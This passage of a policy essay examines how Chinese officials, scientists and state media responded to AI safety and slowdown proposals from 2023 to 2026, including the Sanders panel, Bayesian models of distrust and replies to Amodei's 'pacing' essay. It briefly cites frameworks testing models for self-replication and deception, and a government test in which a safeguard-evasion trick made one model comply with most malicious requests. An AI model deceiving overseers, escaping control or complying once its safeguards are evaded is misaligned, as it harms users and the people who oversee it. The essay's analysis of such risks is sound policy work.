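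Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, is closer to government than any of them. He wants regulators to act quickly with imperfect rules, work with companies instead of treating them as adversaries, and reserve heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. This approach resembles how China regulates AI, and it leaves little room for a law that limits how fast companies may train their models.

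### How they built the association

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how these thinkers built an institution around a minority concern. It is the best evidence that foreign contact has had an effect in China.

In 2023 Chinese scientists began to sign international statements about extreme risk. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, for instance, signed the one-sentence warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. That November, at the summit in Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some of China's leading AI thinkers now wanted China to have one too. The idea became public in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark, the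 American physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

The following month the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, and some took this as a sign that the leadership might agree. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's official institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later showed a similar name on a slide at the United Nations. After months without a decision, the association appeared in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between the rival groups.

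The association also cost little. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association could not test Chinese models before release. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions.

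The founders adapted the name to their audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The document they presented in Paris also differs slightly between the languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems without mentioning thresholds. The foreign audience therefore received a firmer promise, since a threshold is a point at which someone has to act.

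Prestige had all three effects in this history. Foreign scientists drew attention to catastrophic risk, the foreign institutes gave Chinese advocates an example to point to, and the launch in Paris brought China recognition. But Singer and colleagues stress that by mid-2025 the advocates had not won a domestic policy requiring any Chinese company to test its models for catastrophic risks.

### Superintelligence and the Sanders panel

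In October 2025 several of the same people went further and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's newsletter lists Yao among the scientists and "Peng Zhang", presumably Zhang Peng of Zhipu, among the company executives. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a South Korean report, adds Zhang Ya-Qin. Zeng later spoke as if he and Xue Lan had also signed.

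The ban would be far more restrictive than anything Amodei has proposed. Yao nevertheless kept his posts at Tsinghua and signed the London statement the following spring. The party evidently tolerates support for such a ban, at least from eminent professors who sign a global petition that doesn't single out China. However, it risks little by doing so while no government is about to adopt the ban.

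Zeng and Xue next appeared before an American audience on the evening of 29 April 2026, when they joined Tegmark and the Montreal researcher David Krueger for a public discussion hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders at the Capitol. Both took part by video, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders wanted to replace the idea of an AI race with cooperation on safety, which Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described as a break with both American parties.

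Pekingnology published the transcript of the discussion in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, so continuing in the present way is dangerous. Xue, more diplomatically, blamed weak international cooperation on uncertainty about the risks, technology moving faster than governance, and geopolitics. He called the story of a race between the United States and China inaccurate and recommended "safe zones" where the two could work together, including on shared safety standards. Neither asked China to slow down by itself, and Xue described China's regulation as balanced.

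The Americans who objected to the panel treated its Chinese guests as representatives of their government, a mistake also made in the other direction. Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", although both guests, Zeng and Xue, are academics who advise the state and cannot speak for it. The *Washington Post* called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was to let any country other than the United States set the global standard. Zeng and Xue have enough standing for American scientists to listen to them, but critics in Washington gave more weight to their nationality.

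Xue's institute at Tsinghua reported the event under the headline *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The event seems to have given the institute cover to put "existential AI risks" in a headline, since it could present the warning as the joint view of both countries' scholars. It also gave the institute recognition, because an American senator had treated its dean as an authority. The article is in English, though, so it was partly for foreigners.

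### Professors, company heads and Kissinger

When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asks for limits, Chinese readers can ask whether those limits would protect his company's market. Official outlets had mostly left him alone, but they attacked him in September 2026. Critics cannot accuse Hinton of protecting a company's market, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

Professors also have interests, but these attract less notice. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security. Zhou's laboratory builds frontier models and may one day evaluate its competitors' models. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao argued that Shanghai can attract overseas experts and become one of the world's main centres for AI safety governance, which would benefit the institute he runs there. These interests don't make the professors'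 warnings false, but academics seem disinterested partly because nobody has examined them as closely as the Fudan researchers examined Anthropic.

Some executives are welcome too. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, joined Hinton at the meeting with Chen and spoke at the main forum in 2025. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* reported that he praised open-source development, in which China's leading models do well, and asked for built-in guardrails. He also proposed red lines and measures against proliferation. Schmidt no longer runs a laboratory that competes with Chinese ones, and he praised an area where China is strong, so his reception is weak evidence of how an active rival would be treated.

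Alvin Wang Graylin writes that some Chinese participants at the 2026 conference kept telling him AI diplomacy lacks a figure like Henry Kissinger, with standing on both sides (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of reports from the Asia Society). Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in 1971 opened the way to relations between the United States and China, and Chinese leaders honoured him for it until his death in 2023. He spent his last years writing about AI, partly with Schmidt and with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Schmidt and Mundie were both in the room with Hinton and Chen.

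Kissinger mattered in 1971 because he was President Nixon's national security adviser and could say what Nixon would agree to. His fame came later. Hinton, Schmidt and Sanders cannot promise Beijing anything on the US government's behalf. The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements, and a more famous scientist would not remove that doubt. Graylin himself thinks the United States lacks both the officials to carry out a technical agreement and the political support to sustain one.

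### Whether policy came first

Chinese officials may decide what they want and then invite foreigners who already agree, which could also explain everything so far. In that case, policy would determine which foreigners gain prestige in China.

The history of the Shanghai conference supports this. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, shows that the event has followed state policy since it began in 2018, first Shanghai's AI plan and later the national initiatives on global governance. The Third Plenum and the Politburo had already taken up AI safety by the time Hinton arrived. Premier Li Qiang's speech at the 2025 conference was much like his speech the year before, so Hinton's presence did not visibly change the official position. In July 2026 CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, introduced China's new World AI Cooperation Organization in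 *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), calling it an important milestone in the history of AI and promising the views of "global experts". The foreign experts were clearly there to lend prestige to a decision that others had made.

Some important wording also seems to have come from Chinese experts. A committee under Xue Lan wrote the 2021 norms, which called for AI "always under human control", two years before the first Dialogue. At the 2025 conference the academician Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The preface to the state's Framework 3.0 used very similar words fourteen months later. Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before. It is more likely that his Politburo briefing had shown him the subject was safe to discuss than that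 Hinton, who was at the same forum, gave him cover.

The guest list fits this explanation less well, because officials evidently accept a good deal of disagreement from visitors who favour cooperation. If they wanted only agreeable foreigners, they would have had reason to avoid Bengio, who objects to open models. They might also have avoided Schmidt and the American researcher Dan Hendrycks, who both co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the essay on deterrence. But Schmidt got a place at the main forum, and Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement.

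Foreign ideas have also influenced Chinese institutions where policy was not already settled. The leadership had not asked for a safety institute when Chinese scientists began to want one. The red lines also came through scientists, who agreed on them in Beijing in March 2024. That July, Zhou proposed warning lines and red lines for AI. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework to test models for self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research and help with weapons and cyberattacks, which is close to the Beijing list. The laboratory applied it to 18 models. Zhou's team may have taken the idea from Western companies' safety frameworks instead, which are also foreign.

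Officials seem to decide whether AI safety is a welcome subject, and scientists with foreign contacts then have some freedom to decide what China does about it. These scientists have produced tests, an association and voluntary commitments, but have had limited influence inside the companies. Graylin found in 2026 that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He expects proposals about bad actors in cyber, biology and chemistry to be better received than those about loss of control.

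Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, was more impressed, above all by Xi's speech. Specialists at DigiChina also considered Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" (失控) new. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Nobody outside the leadership knows whose advice Xi had taken, and in his remarks he did not call for slower AI development. A better test of foreign influence would be whether China invites someone who asks it to slow down and then reports that request in an official account.

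## Why a rival's safety proposal is distrusted

Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei both warn that people could lose control of AI, but Chinese hosts welcomed Hinton while *Global Times* attacked Amodei. A Chinese official may reasonably distrust Amodei because his plan for a slowdown includes chip controls. The official may also be biased against an American source, and might like the same plan better if a Brazilian had written it. Americans would have to change the terms to address the first objection, but if the problem is bias, the same terms could do better under another sponsor.

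### Distrust as an inference

Suppose a Chinese official thinks an American who proposes a slowdown is equally likely to be sincere, meaning that he mainly wants to reduce the danger, or to mainly want an advantage over China. The official then learns that the proposal comes with export controls. A sincere proposer would attach them with probability 0.2, and an advantage-seeker with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

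Out of 100 such proposers, 50 are sincere and 10 of those attach export controls. The other 50 want an advantage, and 40 of them attach controls. So 50 proposers attach controls and only 10 of them are sincere, which means the official's belief in sincerity should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If the proposal had come without controls, it should have risen to 0.8. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is

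belief after = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the belief beforehand, s is the chance that a sincere proposer would do what the official has just seen, and a is the chance that an advantage-seeker would do it.

| Belief in sincerity before | What the official learns | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Export controls attached | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | No export controls | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | Export controls attached | about 0.06 |
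| 0.2 | No export controls | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | The proposer pauses alone | 0.6 |

An official who starts at 0.2 is hard to win over with wording. Even if the American leaves out export controls, the official only reaches 0.5, which is where his more trusting colleague began. The two can disagree about the same text without either making a mistake.

The last row shows the effect of a costly signal, an act requiring a sacrifice that a sincere party would make more readily than an insincere one. The assumed probability of pausing development without waiting for China is 0.6 for a sincere proposer and 0.1 for an advantage-seeker. With these values, a pause would raise the trusting official's belief in the proposer's sincerity to 0.6 from the 0.2 it fell to after the export controls, leaving it higher than it was at the start.

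Anthropic's measures in November were much weaker than a pause. A company that only wanted good publicity could also postpone pretraining by six weeks without losing much. If a company seeking an advantage would do that with probability 0.4, the belief that Anthropic is not seeking one rises only from 0.2 to about 0.27.

The example relies heavily on assuming that sincere proposers seldom attach export controls. Amodei would dispute this because he thinks a sincere American has to protect the lead over China. If sincere proposers attached controls with probability 0.7, the official's belief that the proposer is sincere would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.47. Much of the quarrel over Amodei's motives may be a disagreement about this probability. Americans who regard a Chinese lead as dangerous will think it is high, but few Chinese officials share their view of a Chinese lead.

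A rival can sincerely want safety while also seeking an advantage. Amodei openly wants both safer AI and an American lead. A Chinese official could believe he is sincere and still reject a plan that keeps China behind.

Chinese officials have some historical grounds for starting with a low estimate. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of American arms control at the end of the Cold War, argues that the United States tried to limit the Soviet Union's numerical advantages without limiting its own strengths in high technology. The Reagan and Bush administrations said they wanted "strategic stability", a term from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. The article argues that in practice the two administrations adapted the idea to reshape the nuclear balance in America's favour. The comparison with Amodei's plan is only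 partly fair, because although its chip controls resemble the older approach, the plan would also slow American companies in the area where they lead.

### The name as bias and as evidence

Psychologists call the biased kind of distrust reactive devaluation, which means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it, whatever its content. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as one of the barriers to settling conflicts. In the best-known demonstration, a survey from the 1980s, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They told different people that the plan came from President Reagan, unnamed policy analysts or the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States is usually given as 90% for Reagan, 80% for the analysts and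 44% for Gorbachev.

The fall from 80% to 44% mixes bias with inference, and the survey cannot show how much each contributed. The plan was the same, but people could infer something about it from its sponsor. Gorbachev knew far more about Soviet forces than the pedestrians surveyed did, so his support was evidence that the plan suited the Soviet Union, and what suited the Soviet Union might have hurt the United States. His name could also suggest conditions that the description left out. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, a 1986 primer from a conservative American think tank, records that Moscow offered to halve strategic nuclear forces if the United States halted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles. Anyone who had followed the news could reasonably suspect that a Gorbachev plan came with this condition.

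American officials drew a similar inference at the time. One wrote that the Soviets were "primarily playing a political game about which they are very serious", in a document published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. He thought Gorbachev wanted to stop the missile defence programme and deflect Reagan's arms buildup. But according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the Soviet chief of staff had ordered military experts to prepare a detailed programme for abolishing nuclear weapons in 1985, and very few people knew about it until the end of that year. Those months of secret work suggest that the Soviet abolition proposal was more than propaganda. Gorbachev may have wanted both abolition and an end to the American missile defence programme, much as Amodei wants both a slowdown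 and a lead.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same pattern in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish hawks and Arab respondents also each considered a proposal from the dovish Israeli government relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. So people can devalue a plan from their own country if they distrust the politics behind it. American opponents of AI regulation, for example, are about as suspicious of Anthropic as the Fudan researchers are, even though Anthropic is also American.

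Another study by Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who proposes it. This could easily happen with AI. "Independent evaluators" inside a company may sound to Chinese readers like safety inspectors if a Chinese ministry suggests them and like spies if an American does. Vague terms leave readers more to interpret, so a proposer they distrust has more reason to be specific.

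The assumption that a rival's gain is one's own loss also fits some parts of a slowdown proposal better than others. It is a fair guess about chip controls, which exist to hold one side back, but a poor one about a rule to keep AI systems from escaping human control, because an escaped system could harm both countries.

### How Chinese respondents react to foreign pressure

The closest Chinese evidence concerns reactions to foreign criticism of the country's human rights record. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) describes a February 2016 experiment that randomly divided 1,200 Chinese internet users into three groups. One group read that a United States spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said that the government must improve them. Another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and the control group read nothing. All three groups then said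 whether they thought women's rights in China were good enough.

The American criticism backfired, reducing dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points compared with the control group. The same criticism from the African Union had no effect. This suggests that a neutral source can avoid a backlash but still not persuade anyone. In interviews with 100 people in public places, Gruffydd-Jones found that many thought the African Union's concern was genuine but hypocritical, given Africa's own problems with gender equality.

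People with a positive attitude to the United States were more likely to react against its criticism, so general dislike of America does not seem to explain the result. Those who distrusted the American government's policy towards China also reacted more strongly, as did those with more national pride. Many interviewees thought the United States would only say such things to attack China, a belief about motive that fits the inference explanation better than an aversion to anything American. But respondents with more national pride had no better evidence about American motives than anyone else, so their stronger reaction looks more like bias.

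At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told the people who had read the criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. When he asked about women's rights again, the backlash had disappeared. He concludes that people had been defending their nation and relaxed once they learned that the criticism was only about their leaders. He may be right, but everyone in the American group read this clarification, so he could not compare them with people who had read only the criticism. Some of the irritation may have worn off on its own.

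Amodei already distinguishes the party from the people. That may help him with ordinary Chinese readers, if they see his words before an editor removes them. It is unlikely to help with officials, and party leaders would decide whether China slows frontier AI development.

State media also influence which foreign criticism people hear. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure on China between 1979 and 2011 and found that *People's Daily* had reported 228 of them. The newspaper was more than twice as likely to report pressure from the United States as from other Western countries, and it reported hardly any criticism from non-Western countries. In the four weeks after a geopolitical incident between China and the United States, it reported about five times as much American pressure as at other times. He infers that the authorities pass on a rival's criticism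 because it makes people more satisfied with the government.

If the same holds for AI, Chinese readers will hear most about American safety proposals when relations are bad, which is also when they are most inclined to reject them. But a call to slow AI is less insulting than an accusation of abuse, particularly if the proposer slows down too. In Amodei's essays, the attacks on the party are much closer to what Gruffydd-Jones tested than the passages about dangerous models are.

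Chinese officials' public statements can also limit what they do later. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises*, tested how Chinese citizens judge their government's statements in territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague and empty tough talk. Weiss and Dafoe also found that the government could raise approval by presenting restraint now as a way to succeed later, or by recalling injustices that foreign powers had inflicted on China. An official who wanted to slow AI could easily adapt the argument about restraint.

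Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who call a foreign act a provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. If Chinese leaders themselves denounced a slowdown as an American plot, they would find it harder to accept one afterwards. A denunciation in *Global Times* would constrain them much less.

How leaders justify a concession also affects whether the public accepts it. *Can China Back Down?*, an article in the journal *International Security*, reports a survey experiment about an imagined conflict between China and Japan. According to the abstract on the Rising Powers Initiative website, the experiment, run in China in 2015, tested five ways leaders might make backing down more acceptable. Approval rose when leaders accepted United Nations mediation, appealed to China's peaceful identity,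 pointed to the harm conflict would do to development, or replaced force with economic sanctions. It did not rise when they backed down in the face of American military threats. Accepting an AI slowdown through the United Nations might therefore hurt Chinese leaders' standing at home less than accepting the same slowdown under threat of tighter chip controls.

None of these experiments dealt with AI, and they sampled ordinary citizens. Territory and human rights also provoke stronger feelings than AI training schedules. The findings are better evidence of how leaders could win public support for a decision than of how they would make it.

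### An experiment that could separate inference from bias

Researchers could give Chinese respondents one short proposal, for instance a waiting period between models like the one Amodei wants. They would vary three things at random:

- **Sponsor.** The American government, a group of Chinese scientists or a United Nations panel.
- **Chip controls.** The text says that American controls would stay, says that they would end, or leaves them out.
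- **Costly signal.** The sponsor's own country has already begun the waiting period, or has not.

Respondents would then say whether they support the plan, whom they think it benefits, and what unstated conditions they expect. If people use the American name to guess at missing terms, that name should reduce support most when the text doesn't mention chip controls, and much less when the text says the controls would end. Export controls should also reduce support when the sponsor is Chinese or international. If people are simply biased, the American name should reduce support by about the same amount in every version.

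Some of the remaining penalty could still come from respondents inferring that Americans would cheat. The text would therefore have to explain how inspectors would check compliance, and researchers would have to ask respondents whether they believed the explanation. The 1,200 people Gruffydd-Jones surveyed might be enough to measure the average effect of an American name, but comparing this effect across versions of the text takes several thousand.

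Researchers would also learn little about the few people who decide from a sample of citizens. They would learn more by running a smaller version of the experiment with engineers, think-tank staff and retired officials. The same experiment with American participants and a Chinese sponsor would show whether the penalty is specific to China.

### How Americans came to talk of an AI race

Chinese readers who look for ulterior motives in American statements about AI can find plenty of evidence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race emerged in 2017, after China's State Council published its AI development plan. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is AI with general, human-level ability) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep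 pace. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

The argument then entered government policy. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips in October 2022. In a 2024 essay, Amodei supported an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

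For years, American companies also cited China as a reason to develop AI faster and as an argument against safety rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan. Amodei now cites China as a reason to keep chip controls while developing AI more slowly. A Chinese reader who remembers the earlier arguments has reason to be wary when the same industry presents a slowdown as good for everyone.

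An article in Transformer argues that the idea of a race to AGI is largely wrong about China. The state's AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 only promises to explore paths towards it. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state project would need. Several heads of Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the think tanks that seem to have influenced Biden's chip policy.

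The evidence that talk of an AI race affects Chinese views is thin. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China trying to promote safety guardrails. This is a single remark that Sacks relayed to Transformer, and the participant had an obvious interest in softer American language. It is still plausible, since it is harder to argue for caution at home when the other side has just announced that it intends to dominate.

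But the same conference gave Schmidt a place at its main forum, although his commission had asked for tighter chip controls. Past race rhetoric evidently does not disqualify an American in China, at least if he praises open-source models. It is also hard to separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the controls. The open letter of March 2023 came five months after Biden's chip restrictions, so chip controls were already in force whenever Chinese officials had to judge a major American call for a slowdown. They might have distrusted these proposals just as much without any American talk of a race.

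### American distrust of Chinese statements

Americans are about as suspicious in return. After Senator Sanders invited two Chinese academics to discuss AI safety, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said China was running a coordinated propaganda campaign to stop Americans from building data centres. He said Sanders was "walking right into it". He seems to have judged the call for cooperation on the nationality of the people who made it and the advantage China might gain.

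An American sceptic could apply the Chinese official's arithmetic to China. TC260's safety framework lists export controls as a danger to AI safety. A Chinese government sincerely worried about AI might include this, but so would one that mainly wanted American chips. The sceptic therefore becomes a little less confident that Chinese safety language is sincere, just as the official becomes less confident of Amodei's sincerity when he attaches chip controls to a safety proposal.

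Parallel experiments in China and the United States, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found evidence that each public thinks in ways that produce a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. They also found that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire when they feel that their identity or goals are under threat. For example, an American who tries to imagine Beijing's view of chip controls may conclude that China has strong reason to catch up quickly, and that the controls should therefore be stricter.

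Actions might persuade Americans more than statements. Powers and Strange (2023) gave American think-tank staff and members of the public scenarios about an imaginary rising power's foreign aid and investment. Behaviour supporting the existing international order generally reduced their sense of threat more than statements of support did. By the same logic, China would probably convince more Americans by refusing to approve a dangerous model than by publishing another set of principles.

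American suspicion also affects how long chip controls might last. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, noticed that Amodei ties a slowdown to the size of the American lead but doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead the country needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

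Qian thinks American anxiety about Chinese AI is mostly psychological. Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is about to catch up. Some point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that Chinese developers are mainly short of advanced chips and memory. Others point to Chinese researchers who return home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

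Someone sincerely concerned about safety could want the largest possible lead over China, since a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But without a stated limit, Chinese officials cannot tell a temporary safety measure from permanent containment. Amodei's estimate that a year or two of extra time is needed suggests a possible limit. If he proposed easing chip controls once the lead reached two years, Chinese officials might still object to falling further behind, but they could check whether the promise was kept.

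## How China answered calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The first big call to slow AI, the open letter of March 2023, included no conditions about China, and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI signed it. Within weeks, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI, but these set no limit on how fast companies could train models.

In 2026, researchers at Fudan University criticized Amodei for not signing the letter and treated this as evidence about his motives. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the letter would have stopped OpenAI, which had the strongest model in March 2023, while letting Anthropic train up to the level of GPT-4. If Amodei's views on safety simply followed his company's interests, we would expect him to have signed.

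### Anthropic's record on China

By September 2026, Amodei had publicly argued for chip controls against China for at least twenty months. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects at lower cost, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using its services. Anthropic lost paying customers through the ban, so greed is a poor explanation for it, but the ban also kept possible competitors from using Claude.

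Anthropic states its position most fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls, stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, and sets the world's rules for AI. In the other, Washington does nothing, and Chinese companies use American chips to help them catch up or overtake. Anthropic thought quick action might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The paper cites one estimate that stronger restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector.

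In the same paper, Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but wrote that the prospects are best when the United States keeps "a large capabilities advantage". It argued that if the two countries are level, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also had some evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. When an American government test used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

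A Chinese official could accept all these numbers and still dislike the order of events, in which China falls further behind before serious talks begin. A lead of 12 to 24 months would not reassure him much either. It is about twice Amodei's estimate of the present lead, and Anthropic said it might be achievable by 2028 but did not promise to ease the controls once America had it.

Anthropic's paper also notes that executives at Chinese laboratories complain about the shortage of chips, while the people who call the controls futile seem mainly to be party officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Anthropic may well be right, but it was discounting Chinese statements because of their presumed motive four months before *Global Times* did the same to Amodei. Anthropic's views on the rivalry have critics outside China too, as the title of ChinAI's *Anthropic’s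 Dogma on US-China AI Competition* shows.

### Two proposals in one essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* combined a plan for slowing down with a policy towards China. Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, would confirm that they had done so. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. On China, the text made requests to Washington about chips, smuggling and data centres, which Stan (2026) lists in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

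| | Slowing down | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Anthropic, by giving outside evaluators the access of an employee | Washington, by refusing to sell China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment |
| How far it goes | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | They slow by no more than their lead over Chinese projects |
| Enforcement | Evaluators check that companies keep their commitments and report incidents | A crackdown on chip smuggling, remote use of data centres abroad, and distillation |
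| Last step | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Democracies keep the largest lead they can in the meantime |

The two columns depend on each other. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei linking them when he calls a lead "as large as possible" a key part of pacing because it gives democracies breathing room. Without the chip controls, his plan would have required either a shorter slowdown or China's participation from the start.

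Amodei could have dropped or softened other parts of the essay without changing what his plan requires anyone to do. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and referred to Chinese developers as projects associated with the Communist Party. A reply from Beijing could therefore be about his tone or his terms, and it is easy to confuse the two.

### The official replies

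*Global Times* was the first to answer, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. The editorial said the essay looked like a plea for global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". This translation appears in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The editorial also called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, which others translate as "Cold War script". The phrase is the newspaper's, though some foreign readers credited it to Xi Jinping.

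At the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on Monday, a reporter asked spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He did not say that AI should keep its present speed, mention chips, or accuse Amodei of wanting to hold China back. Guo was the highest-ranking speaker to answer the essay, and his answer was the mildest.

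Later accounts turned the ministry's complaint about how Americans talk into a refusal to slow down. Two days after the ministry's statement, *Global Times* presented the same words as a response to the American "slow down" narrative in general. By December, Faisal (2026) was writing in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering "designed to preserve American technological supremacy". The claim about preserving supremacy came from *Global Times*, not the ministry.

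*China Daily* and *Global Times* then published more editorials, summarised in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). Both newspapers read Amodei's plan as using export controls to hold Chinese companies back, then using the lead to build a safety regime without China. Both also argued that American companies and security officials smear China to get things they already want, such as tighter export controls, huge spending on data centres, and rules that keep out smaller American competitors. *China Daily* criticised Americans for treating AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest".

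A report that the Ministry of Commerce also criticised Amodei's essay is probably mistaken. Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web, says the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States is pursuing technological hegemony, which would make it the second ministry to treat a company chief's blog post as American policy. The Associated Press also reports angry remarks from the ministry, but in response to an accusation by the FBI and two other American agencies. In the week before the essay, they had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said America wanted a monopoly of the AI industry.

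KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) shows that the agency kept this version when it updated the story five days later. Sheehan and Zhuang mention only the Foreign Ministry and state media. Stan took the quotation from a *Global Times* report, which People's Daily Online reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The reprint opens with an expert's criticism, though one would expect a ministry's statement to come first. Most likely, the *Global Times* quoted the ministry on distillation as background and Stan connected the quotation to the essay.

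### What the experts and engineers objected to

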